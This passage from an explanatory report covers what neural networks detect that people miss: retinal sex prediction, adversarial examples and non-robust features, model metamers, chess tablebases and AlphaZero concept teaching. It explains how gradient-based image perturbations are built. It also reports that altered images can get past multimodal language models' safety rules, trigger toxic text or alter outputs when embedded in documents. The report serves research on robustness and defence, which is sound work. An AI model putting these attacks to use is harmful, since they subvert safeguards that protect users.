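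In the first phase, they trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes. With only 3,306 training images, it did far worse than its predecessors, with an AUC of 0.728 on photographs from Vancouver and 0.658 on a public collection. A control network, trained on the same photographs with the sex labels randomly shuffled, did no better than chance.

In the second phase, Delavari and colleagues used two tools to look for clues. One highlighted the regions that most influenced the network's output. The other changed a photograph step by step to strengthen the network's "male" or "female" output. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. Neither tool shows exactly what the network measures, so the researchers used the pictures only as inspiration for 14 specific hypotheses, such as "vessels have more branches in males".

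The third phase tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, using software to measure the vessels and the disc. Nine differences were statistically significant in the expected direction. If none of them had been real, the usual 5% threshold would have let through 0.7 of the 14 on average, so chance alone is a poor explanation for nine. (The results table shows a tenth below the threshold, vessel coverage around the fovea, which the team did not carry forward.)

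The fourth phase repeated the nine tests on another 400 photographs, with a correction for running several tests at once. Five differences were still statistically significant: male eyes had a greater total length of vessels, more branching points, more branches, more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc. The difference in disc size, which had looked large in the third phase, was not significant.

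The differences that remained were small. The largest, in the number of branching points, was 0.30 standard deviations in the fourth phase, down from 0.98 in the third. If measurements are normally distributed with equal spread in both sexes, a difference of d standard deviations gives an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.30, the AUC is 0.58, so someone who relied on branching points alone and was shown pairs of one male and one female eye would pick the male eye correctly in about 58 pairs out of 100.

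The team then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs, before and after training. Each participant first saw 100 pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and had to pick the male. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the new features followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback. Finally, they judged another 100 pairs without feedback.

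| | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at chance and ended clearly above it, and the ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on sexing day-old chicks, in which beginners did as well as professionals once they were told which feature to look for. The main difficulty seems to be finding that feature.

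Participants chose between one male and one female eye, so their scores can be compared with an AUC. The ophthalmologists' 65.9% corresponds to an AUC of 0.659, which is about the same as the network's 0.658 on the public collection but lower than its 0.728 on the Vancouver photographs. It is also far below the large network's 0.97, so people have not yet been taught most of what a network can extract from a retina.

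Similar scores don't establish that people learned everything the small network had learned, though Delavari and colleagues suggest they may have. Five unrelated features with the measured effect sizes would together give an AUC of about 0.65, but these five overlap heavily, because more branches usually mean more branching points and greater total length. The participants probably also used something else, such as cues they picked up during practice, or benefited from pairs that differed more than average. The experiment had no group that practised with feedback but without the presentation, so it can't show how much the five features contributed. It does show that people can close part of this gap within 15 minutes, and researchers have since tried something similar with chess grandmasters.

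The same group has applied the first two phases to disease. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) used 2,967 photographs of eyes with retinal damage from diabetes. They matched men and women for age, ethnicity, severity and blood-sugar control, so that the network could not easily use those differences. One network identified sex with an AUC of 0.72. Another, first trained to do so on healthy eyes, reached 0.75.

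In women, the highlighted regions were mostly around the macula, the central area that contains the fovea, while in men they were mostly around the optic disc and the outer vessels. In healthy eyes, the network had responded to much the same structures in both sexes. Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetic women may be at greater risk of swelling in the macula and diabetic men at greater risk of abnormal new vessels. This is a hypothesis, because the highlighted regions don't show what the network detected there. It could be tested without a network, by using patient records to count the two complications in men and women with diabetes.

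## Image changes that people overlook and classifiers act on

In the X-ray and retina studies, researchers had to work out afterwards what the network had detected. With everyday photographs, they can instead add a pattern themselves and see how a network responds. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) shows a photograph of a vase of flowers that a network classified correctly. After researchers added a faint, random-looking pattern, the network confidently classified the picture as a cat. Digital photographs store each pixel's red, green and blue as brightness levels from 0 to 255, and an attack like this can succeed without changing any level by more than 2.

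People who look at the altered photograph still correctly see a vase, but they can't tell that the added pattern will make the network misclassify the image. Someone who also has the original file can subtract one from the other and see every change.

### How tiny changes add up

An attacker who has the network's parameters can calculate, for every pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the score for "cat". The attacker then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score, trims any change that exceeds a chosen limit ε, and repeats. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used this method to make the images for the human experiments described below.

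A small linear model shows why it works. Take a greyscale picture of 256 × 256 pixels, which makes 65,536 brightness values x₁, x₂ and so on. The model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A positive score means "vase" and a negative one means "cat". Suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and the picture scores +20. The attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 2 levels and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.002, but there are 65,536 of them, so the score falls by about 131, to −111, and the model classifies the picture as "cat".

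Random noise of the same strength barely moves the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 2, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.002 × √65,536, or about 0.5. The attacker's pattern moves it 256 times as far, although both look like faint grain to a person. In general, the attack moves the score by ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). If the weights stay the same size, this grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number.

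Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested in 2015 that real networks, though not linear, are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly over short distances. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues agree that attacks based on this idea work well, but they don't think it is the whole explanation. Some attacks succeed where the network is far from linear, and less linear networks are no safer.

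The linear model also doesn't explain why training would produce weights that respond to faint grain, or why a pattern computed for one network often fools another with a different design and training data.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks respond to these patterns because the patterns predict the label. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all images. For two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and E means the average over all images and their labels.

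A feature is *ρ-useful* if it is correlated with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0.

It is *γ-robustly useful*, or simply robust, if it remains correlated with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change to each image:

E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

Here δ is the change to the image, and "inf" means the lowest value the attacker can reach with any allowed δ. A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

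An attacker can shift the value of a linear feature by the same amount in every image, so the feature's robust usefulness is its usefulness minus that amount. Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.6. If the attacker can shift the first by at most 0.2, its robust usefulness is 0.4. If the attacker can shift the second by up to 3, its robust usefulness is −2.4, which means it points to the wrong class under attack.

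Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features equally, just as the lymph-node classifier could use anything in the pixels that lowered its loss. Non-robust features are a kind of shortcut, and they are hard to catch with an ordinary outcome test because they lead to correct answers on ordinary photographs.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the imperceptible pattern matched the label. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

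1. Train a network on the original photographs in the usual way.
2. Give each training photograph a new target class.
3. Alter the photograph slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the altered photograph with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these photographs and labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

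Each image was changed only slightly. The square root of the sum of all squared changes could not exceed 0.5, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the largest allowed change alters each value by about 2.3 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. To a person, the training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

In one version of the experiment, the target class was random. In the other, each class took the label of the next one on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". The team repeated the experiment on nine broad classes from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

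| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | about 11% |

The last version is the most informative, because a network that learned from what people can see in those photographs would call an ordinary dog a frog and get almost every test image wrong. The new network recognised 43.7% of the images correctly, and its answers matched the shifted labels for only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the faint pattern than from the visible animal.

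The team ran a control in which a network that resists such attacks generated the alterations. These alterations contain little non-robust information, and the result reversed. Only 5.8% of the new network's answers were correct, while 65.5% matched the shifted labels. Without a useful hidden pattern, the network learned what a person would have learned from the same pictures.

The resistant network came from *adversarial training*, which finds the most damaging allowed change to each training image at each step and trains the network to label the changed image correctly. Ilyas and colleagues also used such a network to remove non-robust features from the data. To replace a photograph, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted it until the resistant network's internal features for the two images matched. They then trained a new network on the replacements without adversarial training.

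| Network (CIFAR-10) | No attack | Attack limit 0.25 | Attack limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt from a resistant network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data therefore gave the new network much of the resistance. This is good evidence that the vulnerability comes partly from the photographs, and not only from how people design and train networks. The adversarially trained network is more resistant, but it is less accurate on unaltered images.

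The theory could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs probably learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses a feature in one reverses it in the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label set. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from that set.

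### Objections to the experiment

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several replies, together with Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues' *Discussion and Author Responses*. Gabriel Goh pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that the version with random labels doesn't fully separate hidden from visible features. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random labels, its average product with the label is 0. If the alteration shifts the feature by 0.1 towards the new label, the average rises to 0.1, and a network can learn a little from that. The resistant-network control fits this objection, because it still produced 25.2% accuracy with random labels, well above guessing.

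Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the shifted labels to deal with this problem. With these labels, the visible feature starts at −1, and a nudge of 0.1 only brings it to −0.9, so it still points to the wrong class. This seems right to me, and it makes 43.7% a better figure to rely on than 63.3%.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might be copying the old one through its labels, which is called distillation. He showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of mislabelled data. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the result holds across different network designs, so the new network can't be copying the old one's parameters. It could be copying the old one's features, as Engstrom and colleagues themselves hypothesize, but those features would work on new photographs only if they were useful there.

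Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and contain nothing a new network can learn from. They are errors specific to one network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that fixing such errors would still leave networks vulnerable, because the useful features would remain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs".

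*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. The 2019 experiments don't address this, because they test only classification of the same kinds of photographs. The networks trained on shifted and random labels scored 44% and 55%, respectively, on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images. The hidden patterns therefore predict labels in more than one test set, but they may be much less helpful for other tasks.

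Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer added that a network can learn to classify photographs from their finest detail alone, much like the networks that recognised race in filtered X-rays.

### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

Adversarial examples show that networks react to differences people overlook, but networks also ignore differences that people find obvious. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for such cases by adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activity in a network as a particular natural image or sound. Ilyas and colleagues used a similar method to rebuild their training images.

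A *model metamer* is an input that a network processes as equivalent to a natural one from a chosen stage onwards. The name comes from colour vision, where *metamers* are physically different lights that look the same to people. Each stage of a network receives only the output of the one before, so once a stage discards a difference between two images, no later stage can recover it. Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the activity it produced matched that of the original far better than chance and the network classified both the same way.

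In the main experiments, about 20 people per experiment then assigned each resulting image to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. The team tested ten image networks, some among the best available predictors of activity in the primate visual system. Metamers from early stages looked much like the originals, but at the latest stages human recognition was near chance and many of the images looked like noise. Two speech networks gave a similar result when people had to pick the spoken word from 793 possibilities.

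A perceptual *invariance* is a change that doesn't affect the response. People recognise a dog from the front or the side, and a network trained to label photographs has to learn something similar. The metamers show that the network also learns invariances that people don't have, so it can label something like television static a dog. One likely reason is that the network is trained only on natural photographs, which never include such static. Testing it on additional natural photographs wouldn't reveal the problem.

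Training networks without category labels, or training them to rely less on texture and more on shape, did not make their late-stage metamers any easier to recognise. Adversarial training did, while training with random noise of the same size did not. Even with adversarial training, people recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the ones most resistant to attacks did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers, so resistance to attacks is a poor measure of how closely a network's perception matches a person's.

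Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise, which suggests that many of the extra invariances are specific to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes a follow-up that matched an image to several networks at once. This produced natural-looking, recognisable metamers for convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, but not for transformers. Some groups of adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but were still hard for people to recognise.

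### People respond slightly to the same changes

People are less blind to these patterns than the vase example suggests. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone found that people can often predict which label a machine will give to an adversarial image, though their images included television static and collages with fairly visible clues. Dujmović and colleagues repeated this kind of test in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

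Veerabadran and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind used much subtler changes. In their first experiment, 38 people saw an image for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a distracting pattern, and had to choose between two classes, such as dog and cat. Their error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the image contained a change designed to make networks classify it as the other class than when it contained the same change turned upside down. This experiment allowed changes of up to 32 levels, which may have been large enough to cover up important details.

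The later experiments used limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and gave people as much time as they wanted. In the most convincing one, about 390 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered to push networks towards a different class. For a photograph of an omelette, the classes might be "cat" and "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the image that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Someone who preferred the sharper or less distorted image would choose the same one both times, so such a preference cannot explain the result.

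People chose the image that matched the question about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over the four limits on how much the images were changed. With the smallest limit, they chose it on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the changes chose it on 85.3%.

An effect of 2 percentage points is tiny. One person would need about 2,500 trials to score two standard errors above chance, and each participant completed only 96, not counting attention checks. The ophthalmologists in the retina study also scored about 2 points above chance before their training, and that counted as guessing. The effect is detectable here because there were many participants. Elsayed and Mozer report that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, so they seem to pick up some of the information without noticing. This doesn't help an evaluator who has to judge a single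 image, and people still had little trouble naming what was in the altered photographs.

People's choices also depended on the type of network. When they compared changes of up to 16 levels, they chose those made with transformers over those made with convolutional networks 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformers' changes followed the edges of objects more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images, but that networks give them far more weight.

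### Current vision and multimodal models

The gap has narrowed in networks trained to resist attacks, but ordinary training has not closed it. Veerabadran and colleagues noted in 2023 that larger networks and training sets had made machines more reliable than people on some kinds of noisy images. Adversarial changes are a harder test because an attacker chooses the worst change instead of a random one.

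Many current language models accept images as well as text, often through a separate network that turns an image into features the language model can use. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested such systems with image changes of up to 8 levels out of 255. Systems that used the standard version of CLIP, a widely used image network, were severely vulnerable. Versions of CLIP that other researchers had adapted to resist attacks gave only limited protection. Networks adversarially trained on very large collections of images and text did much better. Malik found that this kind of training mattered more than the size of an image-only network, and that it also reduced the amount of toxic text that altered images could trigger.

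These attacks work best when the attacker has the model's parameters, which companies usually keep secret for their largest systems. Claims about attacks on such systems differ. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites one paper that claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which are no longer OpenAI's newest models. It also cites another that reports failures to find altered images that get around the safety rules of several models at once. These two titles don't establish how vulnerable today's commercial systems are. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a specially made image inside a document can change a model's text output, and that defences for systems that combine images and text "do not yet form an established class".

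Adversarial training also seems to bring networks closer to human vision, as it did with the metamers. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compares networks with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. It reports that adversarially trained networks respond to tiny, targeted image changes in ways that resemble the brain's coding, while standard networks do not.

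*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images generated to lie on the border between two of a network's categories. People differed in how they classified these images, so the measured gap between human and machine perception depends on which people take part and which network is tested.

People's measured accuracy also depends on how the test treats guessing. With ten categories, someone who sees nothing will still guess right about one time in ten. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) presents a test in which people see one altered image at a time, with a button for each of the ten categories and one marked "Cannot tell". The extra button helps separate people who still recognise something in a badly degraded image from lucky guessers.

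## Chess and Go moves that experts cannot explain

Chess and Go have no perception gap, because players work from the same board as the program and can list every legal move. Programs still make moves that lifelong experts can't explain, which is a comprehension gap. Whether there is also a checking gap depends on the position. Computers have worked out the result of best play by both sides for chess positions with few pieces. For all other positions, people have only a program's estimate and its record of wins.

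### Solving an ending from the last move

An *endgame tablebase* is a database of every position that can arise with a given set of chess pieces. It lists each position's result if neither side makes a mistake, and usually how long the win takes. Programs build these tables by *retrograde analysis*, which starts from checkmate and works backwards. In *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, Stiller (1996) credits the modern method to a 1965 paper by the mathematician Richard Bellman.

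One of the smallest endings is king and queen against king. If White has the queen, the program proceeds as follows:

1. List every legal position, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Label a position 0 if Black is in checkmate.
3. Label a position 1 if White can move to a 0.
4. Label a position 2 if it is Black's turn and every legal move leads to a 1.
5. Label a position 3 if it has no label yet and White can move to a 2. Continue in the same way until a round adds no new labels.

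Here are six of those positions. Letters a to h name the columns of the board, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows.

| Label | White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 0 | c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | b8 | White | Queen to b7 gives a 0 |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | d8 | White | Queen to d7 gives a 0 |
| 2 | c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | The only legal moves, to b8 and d8, both give a 1 |
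| 3 | c5 | h7 | c8 | White | King to c6 gives a 2 |

In the last position, White therefore forces mate in three *half-moves* (single moves by either side). If it were Black's turn instead, the king could go to b8 and avoid immediate mate, so that position gets no label in the round of 2s and is labeled 4 later.

In general, if d is the label, then

White to move: d = 1 + the smallest d that White can move to.

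Black to move: d = 1 + the largest d that Black can move to, provided every legal move leads to a White win.

Positions still unlabeled at the end are draws. For example, with the Black king on a8, the White queen on b6, the White king on c5 and Black to move, Black has no legal move but is not in check. This is stalemate, and no chain of labels leads back to it from a checkmate.

The program has to consider only ten squares for the Black king, because rotating or reflecting the board covers the rest. That leaves at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, and White never needs more than ten moves to mate. Each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by about 60, or more if pawns are involved. The complete tables for seven pieces, counting both kings, cover about 424 trillion positions. After a capture, the program looks up the result in a smaller table.

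A second program then compares each label with the labels of the positions one move away, which doesn't require anyone to understand the moves. A person can check any single position this way, as in the example above, but not all 424 trillion, so people who accept the whole table are relying on the software that built and verified it. Since 2020, the international federation for correspondence chess, which people play by exchanging moves over days or weeks, has let players claim a win or draw from tables of up to seven pieces.

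### Wins that take hundreds of moves

Two common measures of a long win are *depth to mate* and *depth to conversion*. Depth to mate counts the moves until checkmate. Depth to conversion stops earlier if a capture or pawn promotion leads to a simpler ending that is already won. Both assume that the winning side takes the fastest route and the losing side holds out as long as possible. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) traces how the record lengths grew.

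| Pieces, including kings | Longest known win, to conversion | Longest known win, to mate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 243 moves | 262 moves |
| 7 | 517 moves | 549 moves |
| 8 (endings without pawns) | 584 moves | – |

The physicist Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found the 517-move win in 2006. White has a queen and a knight against a rook, a bishop and a knight. Lichess's announcement *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* gives the same length, 1,034 half-moves, for the longest resistance in the finished tables. The 549-move record starts with a White pawn, which becomes a knight after six moves. In an email quoted by ChessBase, Bourzutschky wrote that the real difficulty is the queen-and-knight ending that follows. He prefers to count moves to conversion, the point at which a capture or promotion changes the material, because a few preliminary captures or promotions can inflate a record.

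The longest eight-piece win that Bourzutschky's search found takes 584 moves. Many people had expected more than 1,000, because the record had roughly doubled with each added piece. A longer win may yet be found, since the full eight-piece tables don't exist, but Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set of 63 tebibytes that anyone can consult. The set covers only about 1.3% of eight-piece positions but, by the site's estimate, about half of those that arise in actual games.

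These wins would not count in most tournament games, because the fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. The records are proven results for chess played without that rule.

### What specialists made of the tables

Some of the tables' results contradicted centuries of expert opinion. Stiller recounts that Salvio in 1634 and Lolli in 1763 judged queen against two bishops a general draw, and that this view largely held until Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, found wins of up to 71 moves. In 1851 Kling and Horwitz described a fortress that they believed would save a knight against two bishops, but the tables show that the bishops generally win.

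The specialists sometimes disagreed, and the tables showed who was right. Around 1900, Friedrich Amelung studied rook and bishop against two knights and claimed that the side with the knights would lose. Max Euwe, a mathematician and world champion, thought Amelung had overstated his case. The side with the rook wins in 95% of positions, so Amelung was much closer to the truth. But he had died in 1909, and most people had forgotten his work. Thompson's computer analysis also confirmed Alfred Crosskill's 1864 claim that rook and bishop against rook could take more than fifty moves to win.

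Knowing the correct result hasn't made the longest wins understandable. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé played through Stiller's six-piece wins and concluded that a grandmaster would handle them no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. In *An ultimate Steel King* (2006), a page of his online chess diary, he gives a 330-move win found by Bourzutschky and Konoval and calls such play "weird, incomprehensible and beautiful". In that win, White's knight stands on one square for 76 moves and later on another for 54.

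No plan is visible partly because the table contains only distances, and partly because the moves depend on which distance the program was told to minimise. In one listing of the 243-move win, White takes a knight at the end because this is the fastest conversion, although a rook check would have led to mate one move sooner. Krabbé puts an exclamation mark after every move that is the only one to win. Most of the 517 moves in the longest seven-piece win have none, so White could have played something else and still won, perhaps more slowly. White seems to have less room for error in the six-piece record. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) introduces it with the warning that in most cases "the slightest inaccuracy leads to an immediate draw".

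Like the twelve numbers at the start of the report, the tables' moves look arbitrary to people who see only the output, but a short rule produces them. A person who learned the rule for the twelve numbers could apply it with a pencil. The rule for the endings requires the labels of trillions of other positions, so learning it doesn't help anyone play like the tables.

People have learned from the tables in easier endings. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books based on them and expected analysts to keep finding more human-friendly explanations. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes how the young Peter Leko, later a challenger for the world championship, worked out a winning strategy in his head overnight and then played it flawlessly against the computer. This anecdote suggests that some table wins contain a method that a gifted player can find, though nobody has shown whether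 the longest ones do.

### Moves that rest on an estimate

With more pieces on the board, a program has to estimate. *AlphaZero*, built by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network has two outputs. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and the *value* estimates the final result. A *Monte Carlo tree search* uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, spending more time on the promising ones, and AlphaZero chooses a move based on the results. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, two of today's strongest engines, also combine a search with a neural network. They can also consult tablebases, so some branches of their search end in proven results.

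A correct tablebase entry is final, unlike an engine's estimate, which a deeper search can overturn. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* discusses a position that is a proven win for Black. An engine without the larger table rates Black as only slightly better, so a player relying on it might conclude that there was no win.

The best-known move whose quality can only be estimated comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that move 37 of the second game completely surprised both Lee and the commentators, and that people still cite it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. AlphaGo won the game, which shows that the move didn't lose but not that it was the best one available, because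 the result also depended on every other move both players made. There is no table for a full Go board that could settle the question.

### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal version 2025) tried to find chess knowledge in AlphaZero that people don't have, and to teach it to them. They define a *concept* as a unit of knowledge that can help someone solve a task, and assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. Earlier studies had found many human concepts as directions, but the method would miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated way.

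The search provides the examples. For a given position, it produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. Let z⁺ₜ be the list of numbers in one layer of the network after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the corresponding list for a rejected line. The team looks for the vector v with the smallest total size (the sum of its absolute values) such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

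The product v · z multiplies matching entries of v and z and adds the results. A vector of zeros also satisfies this inequality, so in practice the calculation has to require some minimum difference. If AlphaZero chooses a line because that line avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers. Over three steps, the preferred line gives (2, 5), (3, 4) and (5, 6), while a rejected line gives (1, 5), (1, 7) and (2, 3). The vector (1, 0) picks out the first number, which is higher in the preferred line at every step (2 against 1, 3 against 1 and 5 against 2). The vector (0, 1) fails at the second step, where 4 is less than 7. The first number may therefore represent what makes the preferred line better. The team mainly used a layer with 16,384 numbers. They compared each preferred line with several rejected lines that branch off at different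 points, so that fewer meaningless vectors would fit.

To test the method, the team applied it to concepts that people had already labelled. On positions not used to find the vector, the inequality held in 99% of cases for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for a standard set of strategic themes, and 76% for the concepts used by Stockfish. Ten examples were often enough to find the vector for a concept about pieces. Strengthening a concept's vector inside the network also made AlphaZero's moves fit that concept better, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

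### Keeping what is teachable and new

To find difficult material, Schut and colleagues took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, disagreed about the best move. By the standard Elo formula, the stronger version should score about 61% against the other. (They give 68%, which appears to be a mistake.) The resulting concepts then had to pass two filters.

The first filter was *teachability*. For each concept, the team collected *prototypes*, positions that illustrate it well, and split them into training and test sets. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero whose preferred move matched the teacher's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It trained to imitate the teacher's move probabilities on the training positions, and the team then counted how often the two chose the same move on the test positions. A comparison student trained on random positions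 from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts shown in the paper, the prototypes helped far more, and 50 passes through a small set did as much as 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter tested for *novelty*. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top-level human games through the network. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the patterns of activity in each set, and kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates after both filters.

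AlphaZero's games also produced more varied activity overall than human games did. In the main layer, the activity had 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human ones, although the raw positions were about equally varied. The team takes this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain something new. The difference doesn't establish what people know, because a grandmaster can understand an idea that never came up in the sampled games, so the test with human players matters more.

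### Teaching four grandmasters

The human students were four of the world's top grandmasters. They first looked for the best move in positions chosen to illustrate a concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and finally took another test of the same kind. The team did not explain the concept in words, so the players had to generalise from the examples.

In one of the positions, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side, which Schut and colleagues describe as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Their explanation is that people learn which ideas usually matter in a given type of position, while AlphaZero can combine ideas differently, even though the individual ideas are often familiar.

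All four players matched AlphaZero's choices more often after seeing its moves, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans. This goes further than the retina study, in which doctors learned to recognise a few measurable features, because the chess players had to find a plan.

But the study had only four players, and if each were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would improve in one out of 16 such studies. It also had no control group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary positions or saw no solutions, so some of the gain could come from getting used to the test, or from learning that the obvious attacking move was usually wrong. A comparison with random positions, like the one used for the student networks, would have helped to rule this out.

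The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, not the quality of the move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its choice is a sensible standard, but it isn't proven correct as a tablebase result is. The study gives some evidence that top players can learn to predict AlphaZero's moves in certain positions, but it doesn't measure whether they went on to win more games.

### What a winning record can justify

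Few players will ever receive such training, so most people who accept an engine's strange move do so because the engine wins. This outcome test applies to whole games, not to the move in question.

The program's record is also a poor guide to the particular moves that experts dispute, because these are not a random sample. Suppose a program makes 1,000 moves, of which 20 are mistakes, so 98% are sound. If experts object to 10 of the mistakes and 10 of the sound moves, a disputed move has a 50% chance of being a mistake. If they object to 2 of the mistakes and 18 of the sound moves, the chance is only 10%. The program's record is the same in both cases, so the chance depends on how well the experts' objections separate good moves from bad ones. Their objections deserve less weight if the moves they disputed have repeatedly turned out to be sound.

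A more direct test is to have strong programs play many games from the position after the disputed move, and many from the position after the move the expert prefers. If the disputed move scores better, that is evidence about the move itself, and nobody needs to explain it. The result still depends on how the programs play, so it is weaker evidence than a table entry.

A long winning record is also evidence only about the kind of opponent the program has faced. If a program has won n independent games without a loss, its true loss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, or 1% after 300 wins. This bound assumes that future opponents come from the same population as past ones, so it does not apply to someone who is looking for a weakness.

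Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by creating unusual situations in which KataGo made serious blunders, even though they didn't play Go well themselves. These situations are much like the altered photographs in the previous section.

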